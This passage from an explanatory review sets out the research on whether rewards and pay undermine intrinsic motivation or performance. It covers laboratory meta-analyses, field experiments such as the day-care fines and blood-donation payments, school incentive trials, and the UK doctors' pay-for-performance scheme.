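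Expected tangible rewards again had little effect on self-reported interest, with an average effect of −0.03. Rewards for taking part lowered it slightly (d = −0.16), while rewards for doing well raised it slightly (d = 0.11), which gives Cameron's side some support. Age made a difference here too, as expected rewards reduced reported interest among children (d = −0.17) but not among university students.

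Lehtivuori also calculated how much the effect varies between experiments. For engagement-contingent rewards, the average before removing outliers was −0.57, but the effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie between −1.75 and +0.61. So a teacher who knows the average can't confidently predict what a particular reward will do to a particular class.

These figures might also be too large because of publication bias. If small experiments that found no undermining went unpublished, the published ones would include too few weak or positive results. Lehtivuori used trim-and-fill, a method that estimates how many results are missing on one side of the average, adds mirror images of results on the other side, and recalculates the average. This added 24 results to the 95 on expected rewards and shrank the effect from −0.41 to −0.16, with a confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.02.

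This correction may go too far. Lehtivuori points out that expected rewards include several contingencies with different effects, and such a mixture can look lopsided even if no results are missing. For engagement-contingent rewards alone, the method added nothing. Deci and colleagues had checked for publication bias by comparing published experiments with unpublished dissertations, and found no reliable difference. But only 18 dissertation experiments measured free choice, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

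Deci's group also argued that the averages understate the undermining effect because they include conditions designed to make it disappear. After a few successful replications, journal editors wanted to know when the effect doesn't occur, so experimenters created such conditions. For example, the main analysis used a single figure for each of Michael Ross's two experiments, combining prominent rewards (d = −0.78) with inconspicuous ones, which had no clear effect.

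Lehtivuori analysed 42 samples of employees and found no overall association between rewards and intrinsic motivation at work. Employees with higher base salaries reported slightly more intrinsic motivation (a correlation of 0.19), as did those who received more positive feedback. Performance-related pay had no reliable association with intrinsic motivation (0.05), although the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10) where employees experienced the pay as more controlling than informative. The studies did not assign pay at random, so these correlations can't show what pay does to motivation. Firms may offer bonuses for jobs that people already enjoy, or well-motivated employees may earn higher salaries. The studies also cover employees who still receive the pay, whereas the laboratory experiments measure interest after the reward has stopped.

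### Performance while the reward lasts

Rewards can reduce later interest while improving performance in the meantime, which may matter more to a teacher or employer. In a 1992 meta-analysis that Deci and colleagues describe, Wiersma found that rewards lowered the time people later chose to spend on the activity (d = −0.50) but raised performance while they were available (d = 0.34).

Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, pooled 183 samples with more than 200,000 people. People with more intrinsic motivation tended to perform better whether or not they had incentives, though this link was weaker where incentives depended directly on performance. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, but incentives better predicted its quantity.

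Interest predicts performance less well under direct incentives, which could mean that the incentives crowd out interest. But the link would also weaken if a bonus made bored people work as hard as enthusiastic ones, without anyone losing interest. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure whether interest fell.

*Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) found only a very weak positive relationship between pay and performance, although economists have usually assumed that pay improves performance. The paper collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies, with outcomes that included school grades, games, donations and work. It converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two are related after allowing for the other variables in a study. The average was 0.046.

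They then corrected for publication bias. A study with a lot of random error can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large. If researchers mostly publish significant results in the expected direction, the less precise studies will therefore report bigger effects. Cala and colleagues estimated this pattern with the equation

reported effect = corrected effect + γ × standard error

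where the standard error measures a study's imprecision and γ measures how fast the reported effects grow with it. The corrected effect is what a perfectly precise study should find. In the version that gives precise studies more weight, γ was 0.879 and the corrected effect was 0.014. A study with a standard error of 0.05 would then report about 0.058 on average, four times the corrected figure. Most of their other methods, including several that do not assume a straight line, gave a corrected effect of around 0.02. By one estimate, positive and significant results were almost three times as likely to reach publication as insignificant ones.

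After this correction, and allowing for differences between the studies, pay had no detectable effect in the field experiments but still had a small positive effect of 0.07 in the laboratory experiments. Laboratory work made up 23% of the economics estimates but 83% of those in a psychology meta-analysis by Kim, Gerhart and Fang (2022), which found that pay improves performance. Cala and colleagues think this difference, along with their correction for bias, may explain why the two results conflict. An older psychology meta-analysis by Weibel and colleagues (2010) found that pay reduces performance on interesting tasks.

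An effect near zero could mean that crowding out cancelled the benefit of pay, or that pay did very little. Cala and colleagues suggest that thinking about a reward may distract people from the work, which could happen on dull tasks too. Their uncorrected averages also go against a simple crowding-out account, because pay was more closely linked to performance on appealing tasks (0.069) than on unappealing ones (0.025). This evidence is weak, though, because the averages come from different studies with different people and rewards.

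Publication bias probably runs in opposite directions in economics and in the psychology of intrinsic motivation. An economist who finds that pay has no effect may suspect a mistake and leave the study unpublished, which makes pay look more effective than it is. In the psychology of intrinsic motivation, the striking result was that rewards backfire, so leaving null results unpublished would make rewards look more harmful than they are.

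### What both sides' data support

Since 1994, both sides have found that praise tends to increase interest, that unexpected rewards have little effect, and that people spend less free time on an interesting task after being rewarded just for working on it. Neither side has found this drop on dull tasks. They still disagree about the size of the drop. In 2001, Cameron and colleagues estimated the free-choice effect of all expected tangible rewards at −0.18, close to Lehtivuori's corrected figure and about half of what Deci's group found.

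The two sides still disagree most about rewards for doing well, partly because they have different situations in mind. Cameron's group thinks of someone who meets a clear standard and gets the full reward, while Deci and colleagues think of a class or workforce in which only a few people get the top reward and everyone else learns that they fell short. They point out that most experimenters gave every participant the full reward, as if all of them had done very well. A fairer test would base rewards on actual performance and give a control group the same feedback without the reward.

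Evidence on long-running rewards is also limited. When Deci and colleagues looked for experiments with repeated reward sessions and an unrewarded control group, only two met their criteria, with nine rewarded participants between them. Both found slightly less interest after the rewards, but with so few people the results could easily be due to chance.

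## Does pay crowd out effort or goodwill at work and in public life?

Outside the psychology laboratory, people usually do more of something when they are paid for it. The best-known exceptions involve small sums of money and behaviour that people already managed without payment, such as collecting their children on time or raising funds for charity. Most of these studies measured behaviour only while an incentive was in force, whereas the experiments by Deci and Lepper measured it after the incentive had stopped.

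### Fines for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The parents' contract mentioned no penalty. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came ten or more minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, a little under $3. A babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine and gave no reason.

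The table shows how many times a week parents came late at the average centre.

| | Before the fine | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness at the fined centres climbed for several weeks, then levelled off at about twice its old rate. It did not change significantly from the ninth week of the study to the end. The average for the period of the fine is lower than the figure for afterwards because it includes the early weeks, when lateness was still climbing.

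The fine punished lateness rather than rewarding punctuality, but the results match both of the stronger claims about crowding out. Behaviour got worse while the fine was in force and stayed worse after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini do not conclude that fines generally backfire, and they expect a large enough fine would have made parents punctual. They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve goodwill, in which parents learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them for being late.

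Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centres and this time recorded each family's lateness. The managers agreed to take calls about the study from an outside critic, the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Lateness again rose under the fine, and rose significantly further after it ended. Lateness increased most among the families who had been late most often beforehand. This counts against the idea that the fine destroyed goodwill, because those families had presumably felt the least obligation to be on time. They may also have had the most to gain from a later pick-up.

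Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues did not find the effect when they described the day-care situation to people in an online survey for *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. Respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and their moral concerns about lateness did not shift as Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. People's predictions about an imaginary situation are weaker evidence than real parents' behaviour, but the field evidence comes from a single team and only 12 centres with a fine.

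### Small payments and larger ones

On certain days each year, Israeli secondary-school pupils go door to door in pairs to collect money for a charity. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) told 90 pairs how important the cause was and promised to publish the amount each pair collected. They also offered some pairs a share of the money.

| Share offered | Average collected, in shekels | Pairs that collected nothing |
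|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 3 of 30 |
| 1% | 154 | 9 of 30 |
| 10% | 219 | 2 of 30 |

At the 1% rate, a pair that collected 239 shekels would have earned a total of about 65 US cents. Pairs offered 1% collected about a third less than unpaid pairs, though the difference was only marginally significant. Pairs offered 10% collected roughly as much as unpaid pairs.

Much of the gap came from pairs who did little or nothing. Among pairs who collected at least 100 shekels, the unpaid ones averaged 282 and those on 1% averaged 247, not a reliable difference. But the ten best pairs on 1% collected less than the ten best unpaid pairs (316 shekels against 439), so the small payment seems to have affected some hard-working pupils too.

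Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar dip when they gave 160 university students 50 questions like those in an IQ test. All the students received 60 shekels for coming. Those who were paid nothing more answered 28.4 questions correctly on average, while those who earned a tenth of a shekel for each right answer averaged 23.1. The average was 34.7 at one shekel per answer and 34.1 at three. Larger payments therefore led to better results than no payment on the test, but only to equal results among the fund-raisers. Perhaps the fund-raisers already had a good reason to work hard because they were collecting for charity.

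People seem not to expect this dip. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would earn one shekel for each question a test-taker got right, and let them choose whether to give the test-taker a tenth of it as an incentive. Forty-six chose to pay. Judging by the average results, they gave up part of their earnings for a worse performance.

A small payment does not always backfire, however, and its effect can depend on how an employer introduces it. Kvaløy, Nieken and Schöttner (2013), in *Hidden Benefits of Reward*, hired 139 students to type ice-hockey reports into a spreadsheet. The students did not know they were in an experiment. All of them earned €20, and some also earned 10 cents per report. Among students given a neutral explanation of the job, the extra pay slightly reduced output and led to more mistakes. When a few added sentences called the students competent and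 diligent, the same piece rate raised average output by about 20% and improved accuracy, even though students were not paid for accuracy. Encouragement without the piece rate had no significant effect on output.

### Payment for blood

Richard Titmuss argued that paid blood would be of worse quality and cost more per unit, and that unpaid giving was morally better. Economists often credit him with predicting that payment would reduce the supply of blood, but Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) point out in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* that this is a misreading. Even so, the experiments that followed mostly counted donors.

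Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, invited 262 Swedish students to take the health examination that new donors must pass. They offered one group no payment and another 50 kronor, about $7. A third group could keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

| | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor, or the same sum to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 43% | 33% | 44% |
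| Women | 52% | 30% | 53% |

About a third of the men agreed in every group. The drop was statistically significant among women but not among students overall. Mellström and Johannesson had not planned to compare men and women, and a researcher who splits a sample after seeing the data is more likely to find a difference by chance. Niza and colleagues report that later studies with larger samples did not find this effect in women. The experiment also excluded 98 students who had already given blood, so it could not show how payment affects regular donors.

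Niza and colleagues pooled five randomised studies and found no clear effect of incentives on whether people gave blood. The odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with an incentive (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.63). If 40% of people would give blood unpaid, that means about 45% would with an incentive, though anything from 38% to 52% would fit the data. Incentives may have helped somewhat, and a large drop in donors is unlikely.

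The economists Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reached a more favourable conclusion about rewards for blood donation in another 2013 review, published in *Science*. According to WRVO (2013), a lottery ticket worth about $5 raised donations in Switzerland by 5 percentage points from a base of about 42%, and a $10 gift card in the United States raised them by 7 points from 13%. *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects*, from the University of Toronto Mississauga, adds that a paid day off work raised annual donations in Italy by 40%. Of the rewards the economists reviewed, only a free cholesterol test had no positive effect.

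The two reviews covered different evidence. Niza and colleagues included only published randomised studies, none of them from Italy, and could pool results for only a few. Macis argues that much of the earlier evidence against paying donors came from surveys and hypothetical questions, while the field studies recorded actual donations. The size of the reward also seems to matter. *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues, reports an experiment in Argentina in which only the more valuable rewards brought in more donations, and they did not make the blood less safe.

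All these results concern donations while the reward was on offer. Niza and colleagues knew of no data on whether people kept giving afterwards. In *Rewarding Altruism?*, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim report that offering rewards raised donations overall, but people who received one as a surprise were later less likely to give blood than people who received nothing. They suggest that the surprise weakened some donors' own motives. This conflicts with the laboratory experiments, where unexpected rewards had almost no effect on later interest. Some donors may also have decided to wait for the next reward.

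### Bonuses and piece rates at work

The standard example of pay raising output in a real job is Edward Lazear's 2000 study of windscreen fitters. Output per worker rose after their employer switched from hourly wages to payment per windscreen. Researchers have also studied incentives for fruit picking, tea plucking and tree planting. Results like Lazear's rule out a fall in output while the piece rate is in place, but crowding out could still have made the rise smaller than it would otherwise have been. Detecting that would require a separate estimate of the piece rate's direct effect. Repetitive work may also offer little enjoyment for pay to crowd out.

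Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks*, tested bonuses in escape rooms, which people play for fun. Each team has 60 minutes to solve a series of puzzles and get out. The main experiment covered more than 700 teams of ordinary customers of an escape-room company, who did not know they were being studied. Teams that could earn about €10 per person by finishing within 45 minutes were more than twice as likely to do so as teams without a bonus.

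The 45-minute target might have helped by itself, by giving teams something to aim for or making them feel capable. To check, the researchers gave some teams the target without money and offered others the bonus for finishing within the usual 60 minutes. They found that the improvement came from the money, whichever time limit went with it.

They then repeated the experiment with 268 teams of students they had paid to play. These students were probably less keen than the customers. The bonus again more than doubled the share of teams that finished within 45 minutes. If it had crowded out much of the players' interest, it should have helped the customers less than the students. But we can't tell from finishing times whether the bonus made the game less enjoyable or the customers less likely to play again.

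The students did change how they solved the puzzles. Every team could ask the staff for up to five hints without affecting the bonus. When offered a bonus, the student teams asked for more hints, while the customers' use of hints did not change significantly. The students finished faster but left more of the thinking to the staff, and finishing times alone would not show this drop in independent problem-solving.

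### Cookie tasters who lost their pay

Esteves-Sorenson and Broce came closer to repeating Deci's experiment in a realistic setting. They recruited people to taste and rate cookies for what looked like ordinary market research, offering only more cookies in return. The volunteers therefore presumably liked the task. One group learned at the start of the first session that they would get 75 cents for each cookie they rated, and at the start of the second that the payments had stopped. A control group never received money.

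In an interview with Madrian in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, Esteves-Sorenson reports that the paid volunteers rated 62% more cookies than the control group in the first session and worked 29% faster. After losing their pay, they still rated slightly more cookies and worked faster than the control group. They spent a little less time on the task, but this difference was not statistically significant. Another group knew before starting that they would earn money only in the first session, and pay did not harm their later performance either.

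The volunteers who unexpectedly lost their pay seemed to rate cookies less carefully than the control group, although Esteves-Sorenson describes this evidence as only suggestive. She thinks they may have been disappointed or wanted to retaliate, which could also explain the drop in Deci's experiment. In either case, a company that wanted careful ratings would have a problem that it would not notice if it only counted how many cookies were rated.

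Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also reviewed more than 100 earlier tests of how pay affects enjoyable tasks. The typical test had only 15 participants. None reported time, output and productivity together, although the three measures can lead to different conclusions. For example, one student, who was never paid, might solve four puzzles in eight minutes, while another, whose pay has stopped, solves four in six minutes. Pay seems to have done harm if we compare the time spent, made no difference if we compare the number of puzzles solved, and helped if we compare speed.

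This criticism is strong when time is used to measure performance, but weaker when it is used to measure interest. Deci wanted to know whether students would choose puzzles over magazines when they believed nobody was watching. A fast solver who still liked the puzzles could have started another one. But the cookie tasters had agreed to do the job, so their steady output does not show that they enjoyed it as much as before.

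### Cooperation after incentives end

Economists use gift-exchange experiments to study goodwill between employers and workers. A participant in the role of employer offers a wage, and another in the role of worker chooses how much effort to put in. Effort costs the worker money. In the basic version, the employer can't enforce effort, so anything above the minimum is voluntary, and workers tend to put in more when the wage is generous.

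*Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024), published in *Experimental Economics* in 2025, reports eight experiments. Contracts with explicit incentives could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the experimenters had abolished them, and even when the same employer and worker dealt with each other repeatedly. Most of the loss came from employers offering lower wages. The relationship between wages and effort stayed much the same, so workers were still willing to repay a generous wage. Someone who looked only at effort might have wrongly blamed the workers.

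Governments and charities pay farmers and other land users to protect forests, water or wildlife. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments in which 2,894 real resource users made 44,540 conservation decisions. On average, payments increased conservation and did not harm it after they ended, contrary to critics' fear that people would protect less than they used to once the money ran out. Payments worked better where local people themselves benefited from conservation, but this made no clear difference to what happened after the payments stopped.

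The experiments were decision games with real resource users, and they did not track forests for years after a scheme closed. Vorlaufer and colleagues themselves question how well the experiments were designed and how far the results apply elsewhere. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against a general rule that conservation payments backfire, but it does not rule out lasting harm from a particular scheme.

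### People who were already generous or keen

If pay crowds out goodwill, people with a lot of goodwill should lose the most of it. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, tested this with 2,058 people in rural Senegal. Each participant played two games in random order and could give money to a local mosque, school or health centre. In one game they had 1,200 CFA francs, about $2, to divide between themselves and the cause. In the other they had 1,000 francs and earned a bonus of 200 if they gave at least 200.

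The bonus did not grow with larger gifts. A person who gave 500 francs would keep 700 in either game, so someone who wanted to give 500 without the bonus had no financial reason to change. The researchers could therefore separate a change in motives from a response to money. People who had given more than the threshold without the bonus gave 13% less on average with it. The most generous people cut back most, and so did those who were wealthier or better educated.

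The smaller starting sum might explain part of this drop. Someone who always gave half of their money would give 600 francs in one game and 500 in the other, a fall of 17%. However, that should happen whichever game came first, and the fall was much larger when the bonus game came second. Lancker and colleagues think that people felt the loss more after giving freely. But people may also give less in any second game. Combined with the smaller starting sum, this could produce much the same pattern, and the design cannot fully separate the two explanations.

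The study also failed to randomise the order of play properly. About 69% of participants played the game without the bonus first, probably because some interviewers skipped the coin toss. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the two groups were otherwise similar and the results held among interviewers whose orders were more balanced.

*Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (2023) reports an experiment that measured how hard members of the public worked at a task before, during and after they had an incentive. While the incentive was on offer, a small payment raised performance as much as a large one. The large payment strongly crowded out motivation among people who were highly motivated at the start, but neither payment did so among people with little motivation.

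This seems to contradict Gneezy and Rustichini's advice to pay enough or not at all, but they measured performance while people were being paid, and their small payments were almost worthless. A payment can be large enough to prevent a drop in effort while it lasts and still leave keen people less willing to work without it.

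## What happens when people are paid for steps as well as, or instead of, results?

People usually do more of the intermediate steps they are paid for. In some trials the final result also improved, and in others it hardly changed. In a few, people neglected work that earned nothing. Most of the trials paid for steps instead of results, but a British scheme for family doctors paid for both.

### Books, test scores and grades

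*Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports trials with about 27,000 pupils in 203 schools in Dallas, New York and Chicago. Half the schools, chosen at random, offered payments for a year. Dallas paid for a step, reading books, while New York and Chicago paid for results. The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, on tests for which pupils were not paid.

| City and age | Payment | Reading | Maths |
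|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, about 7 to 8 | $2 for each book, after passing a short quiz on it | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| New York, about 9 to 10 | $5 for taking a test, rising to $25 for a perfect score | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| New York, about 12 to 13 | Twice as much | about 0 | about 0 |
| Chicago, about 14 to 15 | $50 for an A, $35 for a B and $20 for a C, every five weeks | −0.01 | −0.01 |

None of these effects was statistically significant, although the trials were too small to detect effects much below 0.15. Chicago pupils got slightly better grades but no better test scores. In New York, scores did not rise even on the tests that earned pupils money.

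The New York pupils were excited about the money but didn't know how to earn more. When researchers asked them how they could do better on the next test, they talked about reading the questions more carefully or not racing to finish. None mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help.

Reading a book requires less guesswork. In Dallas, where pupils were paid to read books, those who took their tests in English gained 0.17 standard deviations in reading. Pupils in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, scored 0.12 lower than similar unpaid pupils, though this difference could be due to chance. About two fifths of the books they read were in English, and Fryer suspects that reading in English got in the way of their Spanish.

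In the 2010 version of *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, Fryer concluded that paying for inputs such as reading books raises achievement, but paying for outputs such as test scores does not. The 2011 paper treats this as speculation. The conclusion rests on one group of pupils in one city, and on comparisons between cities that paid children of different ages. Fryer also couldn't find out how many books the unpaid pupils in Dallas had read, so we don't know whether the payments increased reading.

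Surveys found no sign that the payments reduced pupils' enjoyment of their work, but this is a weak test of the undermining effect because the payments changed so little else.

### Practice that raised test scores

*Incentives for Effort or Outputs?* (Hirshleifer, 2021) compared the two kinds of payment directly in 45 classrooms in Mumbai and Pune, India. The pupils, aged about 9 to 12, did maths exercises on tablets and took a test at the end of each unit of about six weeks. Some classes earned points for right answers in the exercises, some for right answers in the test, and some earned nothing. In either paid group, a pupil could earn points worth up to 200 rupees (a little over $3) a unit and spend them on items such as erasers and chess sets. A few days after the test, all the classes took another test that earned no points.

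On this final test, pupils who had earned points for practice scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than the unpaid classes, which would put an average pupil ahead of about 72% of the unpaid group. Pupils who had earned points for test answers scored 0.24 higher, but this difference was not reliable. The practice rewards also cost less, at about 32 cents per pupil for each gain of 0.1 standard deviations, compared with 60 cents for the test rewards.

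Pupils with practice rewards mastered more of the material in the modules and needed fewer questions to do it, so they were probably concentrating harder. Pupils with test rewards did no better in the modules than pupils in the unpaid classes, even though practising was an obvious way to earn more points later.

In this trial the paid step was very close to the result. The tests drew on the same pool of questions as the modules. A pupil completed a module only after getting eight of the last ten questions right, so it would have been hard to earn many points without learning the material. But Hirshleifer could not observe whether pupils gave less attention to the teacher or to other classwork. About a quarter of pupils didn't take the final test, often because teachers thought they weren't ready for it, so the results may not apply to the weakest pupils.

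A trial in the Indian state of Karnataka found less difference between paying maternity-care providers for the care they gave and paying them for their patients' health. All the providers, including a comparison group offered neither payment, received official guidelines on good care. According to J-PAL, a research centre for randomised trials, a provider could earn up to about $2,700, slightly more than 15% of a specialist doctor's salary in the state. About a year later, researchers surveyed the providers and 2,895 women who had recently given birth.

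Hirshleifer reports that the two contracts were equally effective, but that paying for care achieved much more for the money. Miller, Mohanan and colleagues (2021), in *Different strokes for different folks?*, add that the most qualified providers may have done better when the contract paid for results. These providers may have known useful steps that were not on the paid list.

### Rewards that arrive sooner

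Rewards for steps usually come sooner than rewards for final results, which may help people who find it hard to work for a distant reward. Before the trial in Mumbai and Pune, Hirshleifer tested pupils' patience by offering them choices between earlier and later rewards. About 16% were present-biased, meaning they were more impatient about a week's wait starting today than about the same wait starting a week later. The practice rewards raised these pupils' scores by 0.28 standard deviations more than they raised other pupils'. But the practice rewards also worked well for pupils who were not present-biased, so present bias can't fully explain the advantage of rewarding practice.

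Prompt payment might also make a task more interesting. The psychologists Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach claimed that people become more interested in a task when the reward comes immediately than when it comes later. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Immediate External Rewards Really Enhance Intrinsic Motivation?*, suspected that people might mistake their pleasure at prompt payment for enjoyment of the task, but their experiments supported the original claim.

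In one experiment, Chinese university students read extracts from *Meditations* and rated their interest out of 7. All the students received a basic payment, and some also expected a bonus of 5 yuan, less than a dollar, either straight after the experiment or three days later. The average rating was 5.15 with the immediate bonus, 4.41 with the delayed bonus and 3.77 with no bonus. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

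Liu and colleagues suspected that anticipating money had inflated the ratings, so they had another 58 students come back after three days for a second reading. Some had already received their bonus and expected nothing more, while the others were about to get theirs. If the suspicion was right, the second group should have given higher ratings, but the students who had been paid promptly still reported more interest (5.18 against 4.41). In a further experiment, prompt payment again raised interest, while increasing the bonus from 5 to 7 yuan had no clear effect.

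These results are less firm than Liu and colleagues suggest. Two of the main comparisons only just reached statistical significance, and all of them used ratings rather than the free-choice measure. Students may also have come to associate the book with the pleasure of a prompt bonus, an explanation Liu and colleagues consider. Nobody earned money for separate steps within the task, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about step rewards.

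### Maths exercises in Houston

A year-long trial in Houston greatly increased how much pupils practised maths but did much less for their scores (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2016, *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education*). In the trial, 25 schools chosen at random from 50 paid pupils aged about 10 to 11 to master maths objectives. Pupils practised on worksheets and earned $2 for each objective once they got at least four out of five questions right on a computer test. Their parents earned another $2 per objective and $20 for each meeting with a teacher, and teachers could earn bonuses too. The average pupil earned $227.

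Pupils in the paying schools mastered about two and a half times as many objectives as those in the other schools. When the payment briefly rose from $2 to $6 per objective, they went from mastering 2.3 objectives a week to 5.8. Yet their maths scores on the state test rose by only 0.08 standard deviations, and another maths test showed no clear gain. Part of the problem was the choice of steps, because about 30% of the objectives did not match any of the state's maths standards. Scores rose by 0.11 standard deviations on the sections of the state test that the software covered well.

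Meanwhile, pupils did slightly worse in subjects they weren't paid for. Scores fell by 0.04 in reading, 0.09 in science and 0.06 in social studies, though the fall in reading was only marginally significant. The effects differed greatly between pupils who had been strong at maths before the trial and those who had been weak. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each group compared with similar pupils in the unpaid schools.

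| | Strongest fifth | Weakest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives mastered | +1.75 | +0.70 |
| Maths scores | +0.18 | no clear difference |
| Scores in unpaid subjects | no clear difference | −0.11 |
| Maths scores two years later | +0.33 | −0.05 (unclear) |
| Scores in unpaid subjects two years later | +0.06 (unclear) | −0.14 |

The weakest pupils did a lot of extra exercises without getting better at maths, and they fell behind in other subjects. Economists' models of people with several tasks predict this kind of neglect. Loss of interest is a less likely cause, because the payments did not change pupils' average ratings of how much they enjoyed their work. Pupils in the paying schools were 9 percentage points more likely to say they preferred maths to reading. The losses in reading were also not simply due to teachers moving lesson time to maths, since they came mainly from schools where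 different teachers taught the two subjects.

The losses two years later need not mean that the payments had a lasting effect on motivation. A child who misses some reading practice at ten may find later reading harder. Pupils from the paying schools were also slightly more likely to have no test scores by then, which could have affected the comparison.

The average effects on test scores are also uncertain. They were no longer statistically significant once Fryer and colleagues accounted for similarities among pupils in the same school. The differences between strong and weak pupils were more robust. Because parents and teachers earned money too, the trial can't show what paying the pupils alone would have done.

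A companion trial in Washington, DC, paid for a wider range of steps and did not have these side effects. Pupils aged about 11 to 14 could earn up to $1,500 a year for five things, including attendance, good behaviour and others that their school chose, such as homework. Scores rose by about 0.14 standard deviations a year in both maths and reading. These gains were reliable in the first year, but the average over two years fell just short of significance under the stricter test. Pupils also reported slightly more interest and enjoyment than those in schools without payments.

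Paying for several steps may have stopped pupils from concentrating on one subject at the expense of another. But the pupils in Washington were older than those in Houston and could earn more, and either of these may explain the difference instead.

### Sticking to a routine that works

Trying a new approach is another kind of work that often goes unrewarded. The psychologist Barry Schwartz tested how rewards affect it in experiments published in 1982 as *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*. Students pressed two buttons to move a light from one corner of a grid to the opposite corner. They succeeded if they pressed each button exactly four times, in any order, so there were 70 winning sequences. Students who earned a reward for each success tended to settle on one sequence and repeat it.

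Repeating a winning sequence was a sensible way to earn rewards, but students who had done this did worse than newcomers when Schwartz later asked both groups to work out the rule behind the task. Finding the rule required trying sequences that might fail, which the experienced students had learned to avoid.

Schwartz rewarded success rather than separate steps, so the experiments do not show that step rewards are worse than outcome rewards. They suggest that either kind can discourage exploration if one familiar routine reliably earns the reward. Habit may also explain some of the effect, since the newcomers had not practised a routine.

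### British doctors paid for checks and results

In 2004 the National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which at first supplied 20–25% of family doctors' practice income. Some of its more than 150 indicators rewarded steps of care, such as measuring a patient's blood pressure, and others rewarded intermediate outcomes, such as getting it below a target.

*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies of the scheme and combines figures from 11 of them. For each indicator, it compares the share of patients with recorded good care with the share expected from earlier trends. The table gives the median difference in percentage points.

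| Indicator | One year after payments began | Three years after they began | One year after they stopped | Three years after they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple checks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex checks, such as diabetic eye screening | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
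| Treatments, such as flu vaccination | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

Doctors recorded many more checks in the first year, but intermediate outcomes improved much less. After three years, most of the gain in simple checks had disappeared. The comparison assumes that care would have kept improving at the same rate as before the scheme, so the gain could shrink without doctors doing fewer checks than in 2004. Some indicators were already close to 100%, which left little room for payments to help.

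Evidence on patients' health is mixed. Good care for the covered conditions might prevent some hospital admissions. By the third year, these admissions had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions, although other health programmes may have contributed. Deaths from the covered conditions did not fall faster than expected from trends in similar countries.

One of the studies also followed 19 indicators that carried no payment. Performance on them was in line with earlier trends after one year but 1.9 percentage points below those trends after three. The drop was larger for simple checks (4.3 points) than for treatments (0.2 points). Ho and colleagues describe this as possible crowding out of unpaid care, but busy practices could have neglected unpaid checks without caring less about them. Other studies found the opposite effect. Doctors recorded patients' health risks or advised them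 on smoking more often, even when they earned nothing extra for those patients.

### When the payments to doctors stopped

The two halves of the table cover different indicators, so the apparently much larger losses after payments stopped can't be compared directly with the original gains. Ho and colleagues could compare the same or similar indicators in 14 cases. Three years after payments began, these indicators were 1.4 points above the earlier trend, and three years after payments stopped, they were 3.9 points below it.

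Some of these changes were in record-keeping rather than care. The scheme paid practices only for checks they recorded, and it counted patients with no recorded blood pressure as having missed the target. A doctor who kept measuring blood pressure but stopped entering it in the right field would therefore seem to be giving worse care and getting worse results.

Scotland ended all the payments in 2016, while England kept them. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland with England on 16 indicators. After three years, Scotland's largest losses were on the indicators that depended most on how staff kept records.

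| Indicator | How it enters the record | Change in Scotland relative to England, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health care plan | Staff tick a box | −40.2 |
| Diabetic foot check | Staff tick a box | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure on target | Staff enter a coded value, or just write a note | −10.4 to −18.5 |
| Blood sugar on target | The laboratory result arrives automatically | −2.1 to −5.0 |
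| Drugs to prevent blood clots in heart disease | The doctor prescribes electronically | −1.4 (unclear) |

Flu vaccination fell by 2 to 4 points, but these differences were not statistically significant after three years. Morales and colleagues concluded that ending the payments probably had a small negative effect on actual care. They could not tell how much of the large drop in recorded foot checks and care plans reflected a drop in care. Both take time, so doctors may have done fewer of them as well as recording fewer.

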